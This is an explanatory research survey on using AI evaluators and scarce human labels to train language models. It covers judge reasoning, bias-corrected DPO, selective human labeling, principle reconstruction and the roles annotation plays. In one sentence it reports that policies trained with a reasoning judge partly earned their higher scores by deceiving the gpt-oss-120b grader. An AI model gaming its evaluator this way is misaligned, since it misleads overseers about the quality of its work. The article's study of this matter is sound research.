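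Yin and colleagues classify more than 40% of the HealthBench criteria as unstable during training. Under their definition, five dissenting verdicts out of 80 can be enough to make a criterion unstable, so the share of verdicts that flip can be far below 40%. Yazdani and colleagues found that only 1.27% of repeated verdicts differed from the consensus when they used GPT-5.5 without reasoning.

Another of the paper's results is hard to explain. With gpt-oss-120b as the evaluator on legal and financial tasks, agreement with experts rose from 72% to 96%. The baseline's verdicts contradicted the experts on 28% of the items, and the new method dropped only 15% of the items. Even if every dropped item had been an error, about 13% would remain, but the reported figure is 2%. The experts labeled items separately for the two methods, so their standards may have differed, which makes the blind preferences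 better evidence.

### What the evaluator loses by not reasoning

*RAR²* needs repeated verdicts because its evaluator reasons before each one, and different reasoning can lead to a different answer. If an evaluator answers at once, its yes probability p is the chance that a sampled verdict would be "Yes". One pass therefore gives both the average verdict, p, and the variance from inconsistency, p × (1 − p). By contrast, an estimate of a 0.6 probability from five sampled verdicts has a standard error of 0.22. Yes/no logits could greatly reduce the compute needed for this kind of filtering, though Yin and colleagues did not test them.

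The saving is worthwhile only if the immediate answers are good enough. When Yin and colleagues made the evaluator always choose its most probable token, its verdicts became more stable but agreed with experts over 15% less than at high reasoning effort. Agreement rose with reasoning effort on both benchmarks they checked.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found the opposite for brief explanations. When they used average scores, evaluators that answered immediately did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. Explaining first cut the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores by more than half, so the average had less information to use. But small models that chose directly between two responses usually needed the explanation. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. The study's evaluators date from 2024 or earlier and weren't specifically trained in long reasoning.

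*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a compromise in which the evaluator writes a verdict and a probability for each criterion, but no explanation. This works with models whose logits aren't available, but the written probabilities, like any others, need to be checked for calibration.

The disadvantage of a judge that does not reason may appear only when it is used to train a policy. After fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues' judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree whether they reasoned or not. Yet gpt-oss-120b scored a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge much higher than one trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason. Longer reasoning by the judge produced higher-scoring policies, although part of these policies' advantage came from deceiving gpt-oss-120b. Running the reasoning judge also took as many GPUs as training the policy.

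## What human labels add to AI labels

A developer can combine human and AI labels. Google pooled the two and gained nothing over human labels alone, but pooling uses every label in the same way. A few human labels can matter more when they are used for a separate purpose, as the true answers to 1% of the problems were in RLME. The developer can use them to measure the evaluator's bias so that training can remove it, or to replace the evaluator's judgments on the comparisons it is most likely to get wrong.

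### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, have the evaluator label every pair of responses, including the few that people have also labeled. Where a pair has both labels, the difference between them shows the evaluator's error. Their main method, debiased DPO, trains the policy on

corrected loss = (average loss on the AI-labeled pairs) − (average, over the human-labeled pairs, of the loss with the AI label minus the loss with the human label)

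Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs of answers about carpet stains, exactly one answer promises that its method is safe. The evaluator prefers that answer in 700 pairs. In another 100 such pairs, people prefer it in 42 and the evaluator prefers it in 72. Because the loss is linear in the label, correcting the loss has the same effect as correcting the average label.

| Labels used | Preference for the reassuring response | Reward gap that fits it |
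|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 0.70 | +0.85 |
| AI and human labels pooled | (700 + 42) / 1,100 = 0.67 | +0.73 |
| Corrected AI labels | 0.70 − (0.72 − 0.42) = 0.40 | −0.41 |

Pooling barely changes the result, and adding more AI labels would bring it back toward 0.70. The correction reverses the preference, so the policy learns to avoid the empty promise.

The human-labeled pairs often come from an older dataset whose responses differ from the ones the evaluator labels. Xia and colleagues therefore weight each human-labeled pair by how many times as likely its two responses are in the AI-labeled data as in the human-labeled data. If pairs with a safety promise make up 10% of the human-labeled set and 30% of the AI-labeled set, each such human-labeled pair counts three times. They get the weights from a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart.

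### What the guarantee promises

For the method's guarantee to hold, both sets must draw their prompts from the same distribution, and human preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model. The human-labeled set must cover every kind of response in the AI-labeled set without needing extreme weights. The policy must be flexible enough to represent the best solution.

Let N be the number of AI-labeled pairs, n the number of human-labeled pairs, and ν the rate at which the evaluator's label differs from the human one. Leaving out factors for the policy's complexity and the KL penalty, the trained policy's shortfall in reward, compared with the best policy, shrinks at least as fast as

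(1/N)^(1/4) + (ν/n)^(1/4) + ν^(1/2) × (error in the weights)

Under stricter conditions, square roots replace the fourth roots. If the weights are correct, the shortfall goes to zero as both datasets grow, even if the evaluator does not improve. Halving how often the evaluator disagrees with people halves the number of human labels needed to keep the middle term the same.

The bound does not guarantee that the corrected labels will give a better estimate than the human labels alone. In the carpet example, the 100 human labels alone give an estimate of 0.42 with a standard error of 0.049. If the evaluator's 30 disagreements with people all go the same way, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.048, so the 1,000 AI labels add almost no precision. With only 10 disagreements, the standard error would be 0.034, and it would take about 210 human labels to match that without the AI labels.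 The correction removes bias whatever the evaluator's quality, but it reduces the number of human labels needed only when the evaluator is already fairly good.

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) found this pattern with real human labels. They had three language models classify news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, and used the results to estimate regression coefficients, such as how much hate speech differs between platforms. On the comments and the protest reports, subtracting the bias from hard AI labels gave less accurate estimates than the human labels alone, for all three models. The corrected estimates were more accurate than human labels alone in four of those six cases when they used the models' probabilities instead of hard labels.

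Another version first fits a small model that predicts the human label from the AI output, so it can give less weight to a poor evaluator. This version beat human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset when its input was probabilities. Probabilities also beat hard labels in all nine, by 3% to 21% with plain subtraction and by 0.6% to 4% with the fitted model. Without any human labels, probabilities beat hard labels in only five of the nine.

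Wang and Li's result carries over to yes/no logits only by analogy, because the models wrote these probabilities as numbers and the study did not train a policy. The reason for the result is general, though. The few human labels have to make up for any information the hard AI labels leave out. Debiased DPO could use soft labels without changing its loss. Xia and colleagues use hard AI labels in its correction, but their proof that a related estimator makes the best possible use of the data requires the evaluator's exact probabilities. That proof concerns measuring how often people prefer one fixed policy to another, rather than training a policy.

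### Experiments with stand-ins for people

Xia and colleagues tested their methods on movie reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and Anthropic's dialogue data. They made each evaluator worse on purpose. One favored the response listed first when two were close, another favored longer summaries, and the last favored text to which its own model assigned a high probability. The evaluators' labels matched the target labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. By default, 20% of the training pairs had target labels.

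The target labels came from a sentiment classifier for the reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the summaries and dialogues, and none came from people. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained policy's response to a reference. GPT-6 Luna was not used in training.

| Task and judge | Pooled labels | Debiased DPO | Target labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, sentiment classifier | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
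| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

In every case, the correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap between pooled labels and target labels. The dialogue gains are about as large as their margins of error, and each figure comes from one training run. On summaries, debiased DPO with target labels on 10% of the pairs did about as well as pooling with target labels on 30% (73.4% against 72.5% with Haiku as judge, and 72.5% against 72.9% with GPT-6 Luna).

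The comparison leaves out a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with target labels, which might have done well. When an evaluator disagrees with the target on 37% of pairs, the difference between the two labels has a variance between 0.23 and 0.37, depending on how strongly the errors favor one answer. The variance of a target label is at most 0.25. For estimating a single average, as in the carpet example, the AI labels would therefore help little or even make the estimate worse. A policy has more to learn than one average, and the extra pairs may help it with prompts that the small set does not cover, but the experiments do not test this.

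A second method gave similar results. Debiased IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and has the evaluator judge new responses during training. On summaries, it raised the win rate over pooled labels from 65.6% to 69.8% with Haiku as judge, but not with GPT-6 Luna as judge (67.7% before, 67.0% after). Adding a term that uses only the target labels raised the rates to 75.8% with Haiku and 72.2% with Luna. Xia and colleagues point out that this term also halves the effective KL penalty, so some of the improvement may come from letting the policy move further from the reference policy.

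### Choosing which comparisons people judge

Bias correction works with an ordinary sample of comparisons, but if human labels are scarce, it may be better to use them on comparisons the evaluator is likely to get wrong.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts with a language model labeling every pair. The researchers train a reward model on these labels, then subtract its score for each pair's labeled loser from its score for the labeled winner. They trust labels with a large positive difference, because these fit the pattern in the rest of the data. If the difference is strongly negative, the label contradicts that pattern, and they flip it without human review. People then judge pairs starting from the edge of the strongly negative region, where the reward model gives less guidance. The researchers retrain the reward model on the trusted and human labels, and repeat the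 process.

Xu and colleagues report label quality comparable to full human labeling with 6% to 7% of the human work on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. Policies trained with DPO on the resulting data outperformed policies trained on the fully human-labeled sets, which the researchers credit to the selection of the data.

This filter could miss a consistent bias. If the evaluator always favors a promise of safety, the reward model learns to favor it too, and the wrong labels get large positive differences. Xu and colleagues guard against gross misunderstandings by having people check a sample of trusted labels, less than 0.1% of the data. A check that small would probably miss a bias that affects only some prompts. Sending people the pairs whose soft labels are closest to 0.5 would also miss mistakes the evaluator makes with high confidence, because their soft labels are far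 from 0.5.

Labels collected this way also have to be reweighted before they are used in the bias correction. People see mainly the pairs on which the evaluator does badly, so comparing labels on those pairs would exaggerate its bias. The formula that Wang and Li use divides each correction by the probability that the pair went to a person. For example, a developer could send people every doubtful pair and a random 5% of the rest, then count each of the randomly chosen pairs 20 times. This works only if every pair has some chance of being sent to a person.

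*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a system that uses human labels to find where a reward model trained on AI labels performs poorly. The system tests the model on human-labeled pairs and retrieves eight similar unlabeled pairs for each pair the model gets wrong. For each pair the model gets right, the system retrieves fewer as the model's confidence rises, for example four at a probability of 0.6 and one at 0.9. Language models then label the retrieved pairs, with the most similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples.

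A single human label exposes a mistake and guides the labeling of similar cases. Human labels also reveal bias in the AI's confident labels, as long as the human-labeled set contains pairs that the bias affects. Eight rounds of labeling produced about a million pairs, and the reward model trained on them helped filter millions more without further human work.

### How much of a preference dataset fits into principles

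Human labels might add less to AI labels if someone could write down what they contain. Inverse Constitutional AI attempts this by having a language model read pairs with their human labels and propose principles that explain the choices. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such principles predict choices the model has not seen.

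For each principle and each pair, a language model votes for response A, response B or "not applicable". A principle's coverage is the share of pairs to which it applies. Its accuracy is the share of those pairs on which the model's vote matches the human choice. If a principle that favors bullet points applies to 20 of 100 pairs and the vote matches the human choice on 13 of them, its coverage is 20% and its accuracy is 65%.

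A principle's accuracy and coverage mean little without each other. In one run on AlpacaEval, a dataset of preferences between answers to instructions, the median principle had an accuracy of 100% on the training pairs but a coverage of 0.4%, or about two pairs out of 520. The model had mostly described individual choices, and the principles' average accuracy fell from 88% to 59% on new pairs.

Clifford and colleagues combined 30 principles at a time across three datasets and six language models. They also tried a refined procedure that discards weak principles early and rewrites middling ones using examples of their successes and failures.

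| How the principles produce a choice | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads them and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| A decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Random guessing would predict 50% of people's choices, and the principles close less than half of the gap between that and 100%. No method could reach 100%, because people often disagree with one another. The choices that the principles miss reflect some mixture of labeling noise and preferences that nobody has put into words, and these experiments cannot separate the two.

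The highest scores also come from the method that is least informative about the principles. A language model that reads the list can fall back on its own preferences when the principles are vague or conflict. The model agreed with the majority vote on only 73% of pairs with the original principles and 78% with the refined ones. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a list of principles becomes a decision rule only when someone specifies how to combine them.

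Adding up yes/no margins with fixed weights, as in the carpet example, does specify this, but the meaning of each principle still depends on the evaluator. When two models agreed that one of the original principles applied, they picked the same response 72% of the time. A single model agreed with itself on 81% of repeated votes.

Different principles can also fit the same choices equally well. On PRISM's chatbot conversations, principles from DeepSeek v3.1 focused on understanding the user's concern and on personal relationships, while those from GPT-4o mini were more about inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice. Both sets predicted about 66% of new choices. Principles that predict people's choices may therefore not be the reasons for those choices.

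### Extension, evidence and authority

Human labels can serve purposes other than predicting what people choose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that a label can have. It can extend the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to decide themselves. It can be evidence about a fact, or about what a community believes. Or it can carry authority, because the labelers represent the population the system affects.

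The roles differ most when the designers disagree with a label. If the annotators' job is to extend the designers' judgment, the designers can overrule them. If the label is evidence, the designers should weigh it against what else they know. If it has authority, they have a reason to follow it even when they think it is wrong.

Published projects give human labels different roles. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened labelers partly for agreement with their own judgments. Anthropic, in its early RLHF work, let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and Coyne classes labels collected this way as evidence. Coyne recommends choosing the role of human labels separately for each question.

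| Question | Recommended role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension | No answer is correct, and the company may style its own product |
| Is this medication dose right? | Evidence about a fact | The answer does not depend on anyone's opinion |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a song? | Evidence about a community | The community's standards determine the answer |
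| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | Authority | The fact is settled, but whether to decline calls for democratic input |

An evaluator is well suited to extending its designers' judgment. The designers write the principles, and the evaluator applies them to more responses than any team could read. The right test is whether it agrees with the designers, which OpenAI checked with its 518 hand-labeled responses.

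An AI evaluator can supply evidence about both facts and community standards. Coyne observes that when a model is used to judge whether a principle applies, it draws on its pre-training data for the meaning of the words and for people's intuitions about them. On factual questions, the strongest evaluators may be more accurate than the annotators. On community standards, their probabilities carry some information about how opinion divides. In Wang and Li's data, the models' probabilities were closer than their hard labels to the split of human votes in all six comparisons. But a yes probability of 0.6 may reflect the evaluator's uncertainty, so a sample of people is still needed to find out whether 60% of them would say yes.

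Authority is harder to transfer. Coyne's conditions seem to rule out a language model, because annotators gain authority by being a random or representative part of the population, with the designers' consent, and a model is not a member of the population. The same paper still allows that an evaluator's judgments might have authority "in some sense". A model can also carry out decisions made by people who have authority. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group of the public chooses the principles, and the evaluator applies that group's judgment instead of the company's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) makes the related point that in ordinary RLAIF, the preferences in the labels come from the labeler and no longer from a sample of people.

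These roles also determine when bias correction makes sense. The method treats the human label as correct and any AI label that differs from it as an error. This is reasonable for community standards and for questions on which the annotators have authority. For a medication dose, the correction could replace a correct AI label with a common human mistake. For company policy, the labels have to come from people who apply the policy as its designers would. Correcting Anthropic's 2022 AI labels toward its older crowdworker labels would have brought back the evasive replies it was trying to remove.

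### Whether principles are easier to debate than labels

Supporters of written principles can reply that human labels are a poor way to exercise authority, because nobody can read a hundred thousand of them and say what values they reflect. Preference data is difficult to audit because, as Clifford and colleagues note, a label records a choice without its reason. Outsiders can read and criticize a page of principles, and ask a company to change it. Hired labelers are also rarely a representative sample, so in practice replacing their labels often gives up little authority.

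The reply is strong when the alternative is a small pool of contractors following private instructions, but weaker as a defense of publishing principles alone. Two evaluators can read the same principle and prefer different responses, so the public would also need to know which evaluator applies the principles, how the system weighs them, and what verdicts it reaches on a set of real cases. Human labels on those cases would inform the debate. They could show, for example, that 40% of people reject the answer that a widely accepted principle produces.

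Publishing a rule lets people read it but doesn't give them a say in it. Coyne warns of companies that call their annotators independent while keeping control of the outcome, so that the companies appear less responsible for harm. Published principles carry a similar risk if a company invites comments on them but remains free to ignore them all.
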